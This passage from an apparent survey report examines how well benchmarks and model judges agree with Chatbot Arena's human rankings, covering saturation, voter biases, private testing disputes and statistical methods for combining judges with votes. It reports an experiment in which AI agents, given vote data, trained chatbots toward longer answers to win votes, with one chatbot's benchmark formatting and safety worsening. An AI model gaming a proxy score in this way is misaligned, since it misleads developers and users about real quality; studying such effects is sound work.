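Style control does not explain MixEval-Hard's fall. Ni and colleagues compared it with the ordinary ranking at release, so the comparable 2025 correlation is 0.727, lower than the 0.816 with style control. Style control may explain part of the fall for length-controlled AlpacaEval, whose correlation was 0.815 with the ordinary ranking and 0.746 with the style-controlled one. Adjusting for style does not always make rankings based on votes agree more with benchmarks. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studied the French site Compar:IA, where visitors also compare two models. Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven capability benchmarks in the study.

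Range restriction surely matters among the top five or ten models, but it is a poor explanation for the drop across all 23. The formula for range restriction lowers a correlation of 0.96 to 0.816 if the models' Arena scores have only about 40% of their original spread, and to 0.727 at about 30%. The 23 models range from Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 10th to 119th place on Arena, so their scores are unlikely to be that close together. Arena-Hard and IFEval also kept correlations of about 0.9 on the same models.

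Saturation can't have caused the fall either, since the highest MixEval-Hard score in the re-test was 66.0. IFEval was much closer to its ceiling, with a top score of 92.2, and still had the highest correlation with the style-controlled ranking.

Saturation is a serious problem for many other tests of current models. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MMLU scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

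**Contamination** is harder to judge. The best score in the re-test was 66.0, below the 68.05 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved in June 2024. Scores should have risen if most developers had trained on MixEval's public questions. Contamination could still have changed the order of the models if it helped some more than others.

None of the 23 models is a reasoning model, so reasoning models can't explain the result, but they may well weaken agreement in newer comparisons. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, one agent trained its chatbot on long reasoning traces. The chatbot scored 66.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's own chatbot version of the base model, which answered without reasoning. Yet voters placed the agent's chatbot eighth of the ten. It often used up its length limit on reasoning that the site hides, and people then saw a short or forced answer.

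Liu and colleagues may also have run MixEval-Hard differently from its developers, which could explain some of the lost agreement. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo in Ni and colleagues' results, in line with Arena, but 4.7 points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the re-test (36.7 against 41.4). Neither model had changed, so the difference between the two sets of results must come from the questions, the prompts or the grading.

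The errors in the re-test also differ by company. All six Google models rank one to nine places lower on MixEval-Hard than on Arena, while four of the six Llama models rank at least three places higher. Random errors would rarely produce this pattern. Voters may like something about Google's answers that style control doesn't remove, or Google's smaller models may recall fewer facts than their writing suggests. In either case, the models differ in ways that a test of recall and reading doesn't measure. Such differences matter more as more companies build models of similar general capability, and this seems the most likely lasting cause of the decline.

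### Selecting or training for the score

A proxy also becomes less reliable when developers use it as a target, even if they only use it to choose among finished models. If a test's scores have a correlation of r with quality, and both follow a bell curve, then a model that scores k standard deviations above average has an expected quality only r × k standard deviations above average. With r = 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average in score should be about 1.6 above in quality. Among similar versions of one model, r might be 0.3, which lowers the expected advantage to 0.6. The rest of the score advantage comes from luck or some trait that raises scores without making people prefer the model.

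Training for the score is worse, because it can increase the part of the score that has nothing to do with quality. If that part is unrelated to quality, the correlation between score and quality is

r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is the spread of quality among the models and σ_e is the spread of everything else that affects the score. With σ_q = 50 and σ_e = 25, r is 0.89. If some developers train for the test and others don't, σ_e might rise to 50, and r falls to 0.71 although no model's answers have become better or worse. (If every developer gained the same number of points, r would not change. All the scores would be too high, but the ranking would be right.)

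Answer length is the best-measured example. Instructions to give more detail raised models' scores on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Researchers have even obtained high scores from model judges for answers with no real content.

Training can target human votes in the same way. In the first round of the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. The share was 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. The researchers then gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days of training, without telling it about this pattern. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its chatbot to write more. Another used a reward model to choose training prompts and versions of its chatbot. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model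 predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the largest gain. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's own chatbot to 35 below, while its median benchmark result rose by only 4% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's chatbot. Part of the rating gain was surely a real improvement, since many of its earlier answers had been too short to be useful. Ratings could also improve without longer answers. Another chatbot gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra kept its place with much shorter ones.

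MiniMax M3.1 Flash's chatbot gained 68 points with voters while its median benchmark result fell by 18% of that gap. Much of the fall came from formatting. On a science test with 1,584 answers, 1,435 lacked the final "Answer:" line that the grading program reads, up from 80 before. The chatbot also became less safe by one measure, as its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on a scale where lower is safer.

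Across the ten chatbots, the correlation between benchmarks and style-controlled human ratings was 0.72 before the agents saw the votes and 0.30 afterwards. WildBench's correlation also fell, to 0.79. Changes in benchmark results and changes in ratings had a correlation of −0.19, so a chatbot that improved on one was no more likely to improve on the other.

These figures are consistent with the idea that training for votes weakens the link with benchmarks, but they don't prove it. With ten chatbots, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.72, and from about −0.4 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.30. The second round also had different voters and questions. By then the lowest-rated chatbot had caught up with the middle of the group, and the narrower range of ratings may explain some of the fall. Huang and colleagues also had no comparison group that received the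 extra training time without the votes.

### Fresh and private questions

New questions are a good defence against memorized answers. LiveBench adds some every month. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, its correlation with Arena rose from 0.91 with 15 models to 0.93 with 66, while MMLU-Pro's fell. MixEval's planned refresh offered less protection because it drew on questions that were already public. *Auto-Arena* combines new questions with debates, in which a memorized first answer isn't enough to win.

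In *DR-Arena* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, the tasks also change from run to run. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Search Arena, a human ranking of models that search the web, while two tests with ready-made datasets had negative correlations. DR-Arena also adapts its questions as an investigation goes on, much as a person would, so fresh tasks may not be the reason for its closer agreement.

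Adding new questions to a benchmark does not prevent saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation with an index that approaches 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to separate. LiveBench scored 0.99 despite its new questions, while Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test with a fixed set of questions, scored 0.22. A test needs harder questions as well as new ones, but harder questions may be less like those most people ask.

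Developers can't copy test questions into training data if the questions stay private, but testing a model on its developer's own servers requires sending the questions there. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes, such as the wrong answer keys in MixEval's sources.

A developer can overfit to a private test without seeing its questions by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. On a 500-question test, the score of a model that gets half the answers right has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If errors were independent, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would score about 3.4 points too high on average. The gain is somewhat smaller in practice because similar models make similar mistakes. Limiting the number of submissions, or retesting the chosen version on new questions, removes most of this advantage.

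Neither defence helps when the grader rewards the wrong thing. The agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment did not know which benchmarks the researchers would use, and every visitor could write a new question. The agents still learned that voters preferred longer answers, because that preference holds for almost any question. A developer can likewise learn a model judge's preferences from public examples and apply them to new prompts. Protecting a test scored by a model judge therefore also requires changing the judge from time to time or checking some of its verdicts against new human votes.

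## How far the human ranking can itself be trusted

New human votes can correct a biased model judge only if the votes are themselves a good measure. A proxy that matched Arena perfectly would reproduce every fault in Arena's ranking, and when a proxy disagrees with Arena, the proxy may be right.

### Who votes, and on what

When Ni and colleagues built MixEval, they found that Arena's prompts are more technical than web queries. Arena's prompts are also more technical than the ShareGPT conversations, and Arena-Hard's are more technical still.

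Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that much of what people ask chatbots for outside Arena is information, practical guidance and help with writing. Arena's visitors ask for these things too, and poetry and film recommendations are among the site's most common topics. Ni and colleagues' comparison uses prompts from 2023, and the site's audience has grown enormously since then, so the mix may have changed.

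The mix of prompts can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model leads another by 40 points on technical prompts and trails it by 20 on everything else. Overall, it leads by about 10 points if half the prompts are technical, but trails by about 8 if only a fifth are. A proxy that reproduced the ranking from the first mix would mislead someone if only a fifth of their requests were technical.

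In the 2023 and 2024 votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. Each network address counts as one voter, so people who share an office may be counted together. About 57% of the votes were on English prompts. Voting is optional, so the ranking leaves out people who read two answers and leave without voting.

### What voters reward

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much different features of an answer affect votes. A model judge, GLM 5.2, scored the factual accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers recorded its length, formatting and tone. Their statistical model then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. For a voter with average tastes who picks one of the two answers, the results imply these win rates:

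| Difference between two otherwise equal answers | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 52% |
| Positive tone | 51% |
| Tentative wording | 48% |

Voters penalize bad mistakes heavily but small ones only lightly. An answer that scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy but is one standard deviation longer than a perfect answer should beat it about 52% of the time. The extra length roughly offsets a drop in accuracy from 10 to 6.

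This doesn't prove that voters like padding, because a longer answer may cover something useful that an accuracy score misses. The judge's mistakes also probably make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. When the researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high, a second judge put an estimated 81% of answers in the same group as the first judge had.

The results for tone give little evidence that voters mainly reward friendliness. But the study didn't measure whether voters reward a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong. The small penalty for tentative wording is a concern, because a model should not lose votes for correctly admitting that it is unsure.

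Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has a commercial interest in finding fault with Arena, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Careful judges often disagree with Arena's voters, as Lushtaku and colleagues did, so many of the votes that Surge AI disputed may be matters of taste. However, its examples include voters choosing an answer with invented facts.

### Whose preferences

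Average preferences can hide large differences between voters. According to Fradkin and colleagues, tables help slightly on average, but 42% of voters prefer an answer without one. They also estimate that 46% dislike emoji, 9% prefer shorter answers, and 16% give no weight to accuracy as the judge scored it.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with these tastes and gave them a choice of ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best for the average user, but 53% of the simulated users had a different favourite. Most of them would lose little by using Gemini anyway. When each user got the single model that suited them best, its answers beat Gemini's only 55% of the time.

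People's tastes may vary less than these figures suggest, because the researchers treated every vote as coming from a new person. Someone who wanted a table on Monday and a short reply on Tuesday would count as two people with different tastes.

Disagreement between groups can also produce an order that no single score per model can represent. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of three models and two groups of users. The last column shows the result if 40% of the votes come from the English group:

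| Win rate | English prompts | Spanish prompts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% | 44% |

In the combined votes, model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model would rank the three models 1, 2, 3, putting model 3 last even though it beats the top model 56% of the time.

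Voting theory offers an alternative called a maximal lottery. Instead of a ranking, it gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random with these probabilities does not lose on average to any opponent. If Mᵢⱼ is the share of votes that model i wins against model j minus the share it loses, the lottery p is the one that maximizes

min over q of Σᵢⱼ pᵢ Mᵢⱼ qⱼ

where q is any lottery an opponent might use. In the example, the probabilities are about 45%, 9% and 45%. A model that beats every other model gets 100%.

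Maximal lotteries can change abruptly when the mix of voters shifts slightly. If slightly more than half of the votes in the example came from the English group, model 1 would get 100%. If slightly less than half did, models 1 and 3 would get nearly 50% each. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the lowest win rate in any group of voters.

One test applied the maximal lottery and the robust lottery to Arena votes, divided into four groups by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery chose a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, because Gemini was noticeably weaker with some language groups. Some of this difference may reflect how well each model writes a language rather than what its speakers like.

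A proxy can therefore correlate highly with the overall ranking and still match one group's ranking poorly. Someone building a chatbot for Spanish speakers should compare the proxy with votes on Spanish prompts.

### Standards that rise over time

Chen and colleagues studied whether people's judgments of the same models change over time. They used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both years, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

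Changes in the prompts or in who voted explain little of this. After accounting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, there was still a rise of 1.63 points a month. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. The most likely reason is that people got used to better models.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier than the use of "both are bad". Over seven months of 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those for one of the two answers) changed by 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval for the total change in that share is −1.9 to 1.9 points.

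Relative judgments were less stable earlier. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its level in May, when there were few votes and few models. A steady average can also hide changes in individual pairs that cancel each other out, and the data end in August 2024.

A proxy should aim to predict the order of the models, not the share of answers people find acceptable. A test that accurately predicted acceptance in 2023 would have greatly overestimated it a year later. Anyone who needs to predict acceptance can keep some unchanged models in the comparison and subtract the drift in their results. Chen and colleagues did this, using only other models' pairs to estimate the drift, and reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

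Rising standards can also shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order. In their own ratings, the researchers count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5% of the decisive votes. If more "both are bad" votes reduce the decisive share from 70% to 56%, its lead falls from about 82 points to 65. A fixed formula for converting a benchmark score into an Arena score, such as the line fitted to MixEval-Hard, may therefore become inaccurate even if the correlation stays the same.

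### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores.

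Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets affect scores more than ordinary losses because a vote's pull on a Bradley-Terry score is proportional to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a predicted 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pulls it up.

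The smallest numbers of votes they found for several rankings were:

| Ranking | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

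The researchers suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is more robust because experts judged carefully designed questions. But the experts can't be the main reason, since the ranking was also fairly robust when a model was the judge. MT-Bench compared only six models, and larger gaps between them may explain much of the difference.

These are worst cases, since losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. Huang and colleagues also tested a basketball ranking, and its leader changed after they removed just 17 of 109,892 games. The two-vote result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Confidence intervals usually reveal such ties, but in some of the rankings, a model that was the sole leader even after allowing for the intervals lost that position when the researchers removed a small share of the votes.

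A proxy evaluation that swaps two top models nearly tied in the human ranking has not made a meaningful mistake. Counting only the pairs of models that the human votes clearly separate, as Gao and colleagues do, would be fairer.

Votes can also be dishonest. Researchers have shown that people can sometimes recognize an anonymous model from its answers and vote for or against it regardless of which answer they prefer.

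### Llama 4 and private testing

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison 2025). *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not the one people could download. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version came 32nd.

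Arena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the experimental version of Llama 4 for human preference. Arena also published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that model, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoji (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks*, 2025).

Real voters preferred the answers of the experimental version of Maverick, but its second-place rank did not show how good the model that Meta released was. A ground-truth benchmark that placed Maverick well below second would have differed from Arena's ranking and been more useful to anyone choosing a model. Arena now requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version.

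Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million comparisons of 243 models and argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticized Chatbot Arena for letting companies test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for.

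The two sides also disagreed about how much a company gains from choosing the best of many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a simulation, but elsewhere gives about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ, and estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

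A simple calculation supports Arena's figure for equally good versions. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores should be about 14 points too high. The overestimate is larger with fewer votes. If the margin of error is 20 points either way, the highest score among 27 equally good versions should be about 20 points too high. New votes after release reduce the overestimate, and halve it once there are as many new votes as old ones.

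Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and a 17-point gap is ordinary noise for intervals this wide. But that noise still changed the model's rank, so a company that can choose between two scores has an advantage.

Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model is harder to judge when the versions really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a slightly larger difference than chance would usually produce. Arena considers choosing the better version a real improvement and part of what a benchmark is for. That is true if the chosen version is better for its eventual users. If it only suits Arena's voters and prompts better, as seems to have been the case with Llama 4's experimental version, new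 votes on Arena won't reveal the problem, because they come from the same kind of voter.

Willison criticized Arena's first response for not addressing the incentive to test many versions and hide most of the scores. The company later changed some rules but did not adopt the researchers' proposal to publish every score. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena (2025) marked the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to list retired models and publish all the votes behind the leaderboard.

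### Unequal access to Arena's data

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had taken part in 20.4% of all comparisons and Google's in 19.2%. The 83 models whose weights anyone can download together had 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had another 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9%, but this is close to the sum of the paper's two figures, 38.6%, so the dispute was mostly about which models to call open.

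The imbalance arises because Arena shows the leading models more often to make the site better for visitors. But this also gives their developers more data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the model's developer could get at most 20% of the data.

To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained several versions of a model on the same total amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but did little for other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the result does not show that training on Arena data would win more human votes.

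That objection is a better defense of Arena than of the proxy, Arena-Hard. The experiment shows that developers with access to Arena's prompts can raise their scores on Arena-Hard, which is built from similar prompts. If the same training also wins votes on Arena, the two will continue to agree, but partly because both reward familiarity with Arena's prompts.

Arena also stopped showing many models without announcing it. Singh and colleagues counted 205 such models, while the official list of retired models had 47. A retired model's score depends on the prompts and opponents of its time, so comparing it with a new model's score is riskier than comparing the scores of two models that visitors still use.

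### The limit that noise sets

Even a perfect proxy would not have a correlation of 1 with Arena, because both scores contain random errors. The reliability of a test is the correlation between its scores and those from an independent repeat under the same conditions. If σ² is the variance of the models' true scores and ε² the variance of the errors, then

reliability = σ² / (σ² + ε²)

The correlation one can expect to observe between two tests is

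r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Since r(true) can't be more than 1, the square root is a ceiling. With reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, it is √0.855, or about 0.92. An observed correlation of 0.85 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.85/0.92, or 0.92. (The formula is for Pearson's correlation and only approximate for rank correlations.)

The ceiling depends strongly on which models are in the comparison. Suppose Arena's scores have a standard error of 5 points and a cheap test's errors are equivalent to 12 Arena points, roughly the estimate for MixEval-Hard:

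| Spread of the models' true scores (standard deviation) | Reliability of Arena | Reliability of the cheap test | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10 points | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

When models' scores differ widely, noise is a poor explanation for a low correlation. It can't explain why MixEval-Hard's correlation with Arena was so low in the 2025 re-test. But among leading models with similar scores, a correlation of 0.5 may be nearly as high as the noise in the two tests allows. In that case, adding questions or votes would raise the correlation more than choosing better questions.

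The ceiling is an expected value, so a proxy can exceed it by luck when only a few models are compared. A proxy tuned on the ranking's own votes can also exceed it, because it reproduces some of their random errors.

A human ranking can be highly reliable without being accurate. If voters consistently prefer longer answers, repeating the vote will give the same result, so the preference will not show up as error. A proxy that also scores longer answers higher will then correlate better with Arena without being a better measure of which answers are right.

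### Whether a blind vote measures usefulness

A person who asks Arena for a letter asking a landlord to repair a wall votes after reading two drafts, so the vote can't take into account whether the landlord makes the repair weeks later. The same limitation applies to votes on medical advice, code that fails a month later, and a summary that leaves out the one important clause.

Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy affected votes more than any other feature. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. It also relies on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which studied private testing and access to data, not persuasion. Its claim that leaderboards don't measure how well models do in long tasks with real consequences is sounder, because most votes follow a single reply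 and voters often can't check it. A perfect answer beats one with an accuracy of 7 only 57% of the time, which suggests that people miss many smaller errors or don't mind them.

Outcome data, such as the signs of success behind Arena's agent leaderboard, can fill part of this gap. That leaderboard also measures how often a model's commands fail. But these measures depend on choices about how to count, too. In autumn 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a new way of counting failed commands that credits a model for a session without failures, and many models changed position. Even a command that runs without an error may do the wrong thing.

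Data on which models people keep using, or pay for, reflect weeks of experience instead of a first impression. Fradkin and colleagues cite research on the market for AI models that found that no model dominates all uses, consistent with their own results on differences in taste. But people also choose a model for its price or speed, or because their employer already pays for it. A fairer test would randomly assign models to people doing the same job and have someone check the finished work, but each comparison would cost far more than a vote.

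## Combining a cheap score with a few human judgements

A team that can't pay for tens of thousands of votes can usually afford a few hundred, and the best way to use them depends on what the team has to decide.

### Sorting, choosing and tracking

A team that wants to cut forty available models to a shortlist of five can rely mostly on a proxy. In 2024, MixEval-Hard predicted Arena scores with a typical error of 18 points. If the errors for two models are independent, the predicted gap between them is typically off by about 25 points. The test would then rank the better model higher almost always when the two are 100 points apart, but only about 65% of the time when they are 10 points apart.

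A high correlation with human rankings across many models is good evidence that a test can produce a shortlist. It is weak evidence that the test can choose between the best two models on that list, because correlations tend to be lower among models of similar quality (range restriction), so making that choice requires human votes on those two models.

A score used to track one model across versions can also mislead if the judge's bias changes between versions. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that a judge's bias doesn't affect a ranking if it is the same for every model. Two versions of one model may write so similarly that the bias is nearly the same for both. But if the new version writes longer answers, the bias may change, and the score may rise without users noticing any improvement. A correlation calculated from models from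 forty different companies can't rule this out.

### Correcting the judge with votes

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap measurements with a few expensive ones. Here, a model judge compares two models' answers to many prompts, and people vote on a random sample of these comparisons. The votes show how far off the judge's average is.

Let n be the number of prompts with both a human vote and a verdict from the judge, and N the number of further prompts with only a verdict. For each prompt, s is 1 if the voter prefers the new model and 0 if the voter prefers the old one, and j is the same for the judge. The estimated win rate of the new model is

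estimate = average of s over n + λ × (average of j over N − average of j over n)

The constant λ determines how much weight the estimate gives to the judge. At λ = 0, the estimate is the average of the human votes. At λ = 1, it is the judge's average over the N prompts plus the average difference between the human votes and the judge's on the n prompts. The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both of the judge's averages equally.

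Suppose 200 people each vote on a different prompt, and 54% prefer the new model. The judge picks it on 57% of the same prompts and on 59% of 5,000 others. The 200 prompts were slightly less favourable to the new model than usual, by the judge's scores, so the votes probably understate its win rate a little. With λ at 0.58, its best value for this example, the estimate is 54 + 0.58 × (59 − 57), or about 55.2%.

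Dorner and colleagues give the variance of the estimate when λ has its best value. It can be written as

variance = (variance of s / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

where ρ is the correlation between votes and verdicts on individual prompts. If people and the judge each choose the new model about half the time and agree on 80% of prompts, ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The last factor is then 1 − 0.36 × 5,000/5,200, or about 0.65. Dividing 200 by 0.65 shows that the 200 votes are now worth about 306.

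The 95% margin of error falls from 6.9 to 5.6 percentage points. The new model's win rate is probably between 49.6% and 60.8%, so a tie is still possible. The judge's verdicts alone would have given 59% with a margin of 1.4 points, which looks like a clear win but doesn't correct for the judge's bias.

The gain depends heavily on how well the judge predicts individual votes:

| Agreement with voters (balanced outcomes) | Correlation | Worth of 200 votes with 5,000 further verdicts | Worth with unlimited verdicts |
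|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.37 | 230 | 231 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 306 | 313 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 520 | 556 |

The 80% agreement in the example is optimistic for Arena-style votes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of the human preferences in an Arena dataset. At that rate, adding the model's predictions makes 200 human votes worth about 230.

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 16,000 Arena votes about 20 models. They kept a few of the human votes, added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on all 16,000 comparisons, and calculated Bradley-Terry scores with a similar correction. The estimates were as precise as if they had used 20% to 25% more human votes, and the rankings were closer to the ranking from all the votes than rankings from the small human sample alone. With other judges, the gain was between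 20% and 35%. A poor judge does little damage, because the best λ is then close to zero and the method relies almost entirely on the human votes.

### How much a judge can save

As the table shows, extra verdicts soon stop helping. However many there are, they can't multiply the value of the human votes by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better if votes and verdicts are both yes-or-no, people label a random sample, and the method uses no other information about the prompts. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the votes.

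They also proved that the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two if it is no more accurate than the model it judges. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of the model's answers correctly. In the best case, the judge's only mistakes are rejections of correct answers. It then rejects 20% of the answers, and half of those are wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the true grades is 0.44, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 1.8.

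The factor-of-two limit formally requires the judge's agreement with the human labels to be at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. This condition fits new models on difficult questions, but not a vote between two closely matched models, where each model's "score" is a win rate of about 50% and almost any useful judge agrees with voters more often than that. The limit therefore doesn't apply to the example with 200 votes. A judge could exceed it there by agreeing with voters on more than about 85% of prompts, but the judges that researchers have tested on Arena votes agree far less often.

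In practice, the savings have mostly stayed below a factor of two. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of expert votes for some of the six models, but never fully doubled it. On MMLU, with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the factor, bringing it slightly above two for Llama 3 70B as well. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

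A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human judgements needed. If voters prefer the new model on 90% of prompts, a judge that always picks the new model agrees with them 90% of the time, but its verdicts can't help to estimate the win rate. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 80% agreement could be biased by up to 20 percentage points in either direction, enough to reverse the order of two models whose true scores differ by almost 40 points.

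Even a good judge reduces the number of human votes needed for a close comparison by less than half. Detecting a 10-point Arena lead takes about 4,600 human votes without a judge, and would still take more than 2,900 with unlimited verdicts from a judge whose correlation with human votes is 0.6.

The basic method also assumes that the comparisons people see are chosen purely at random, but Arena and similar sites choose pairs partly based on earlier votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair. A vote on a pair that had a 2% chance of being chosen counts five times as much as a vote on a pair that had a 10% chance. Their method, PP-Rank, also gives the judge a separate weight for each pair, because the judge may be reliable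 for some models and not for others.

Even large sites need better methods. Sargent and colleagues note that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th. In simulations, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. It did so by showing expensive models less often, so the savings don't mean that a site needs 53% fewer votes. The paper also proves that a site must keep asking people about a pair of models to estimate its win rate with the usual precision, unless the judge is perfect. No judge can perfectly predict votes when people disagree with each other.

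### Reusing a correction

Larger savings require an assumption that a correction learned on some answers also works for others. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, convert a judge's verdicts into predictions of human votes. For a choice between answers A and B, leaving out ties, their formula is

P(people prefer B) = logistic((z − γx)/β − α)

Here z is the judge's confidence in B on the log-odds scale, x is a feature such as the difference in length, and γ is that feature's effect on the judge. The constant α allows for an overall leaning towards one answer, and β is above 1 if the judge is overconfident. With β = 2 and no other adjustment, if the judge assigns B a probability of 90%, the formula predicts that 75% of people would prefer B.

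The researchers tested this on six judges, using 5,000 Arena comparisons and about 2,800 graded answers from a benchmark called BigGen Bench. They fitted the formula to between 20 and 320 human labels and checked it on prompts they had set aside. Even without features such as length, the corrected verdicts predicted human judgements better than the raw ones. An ordinary logistic regression did about as well on the Arena data, so the human labels probably matter more than this particular formula.

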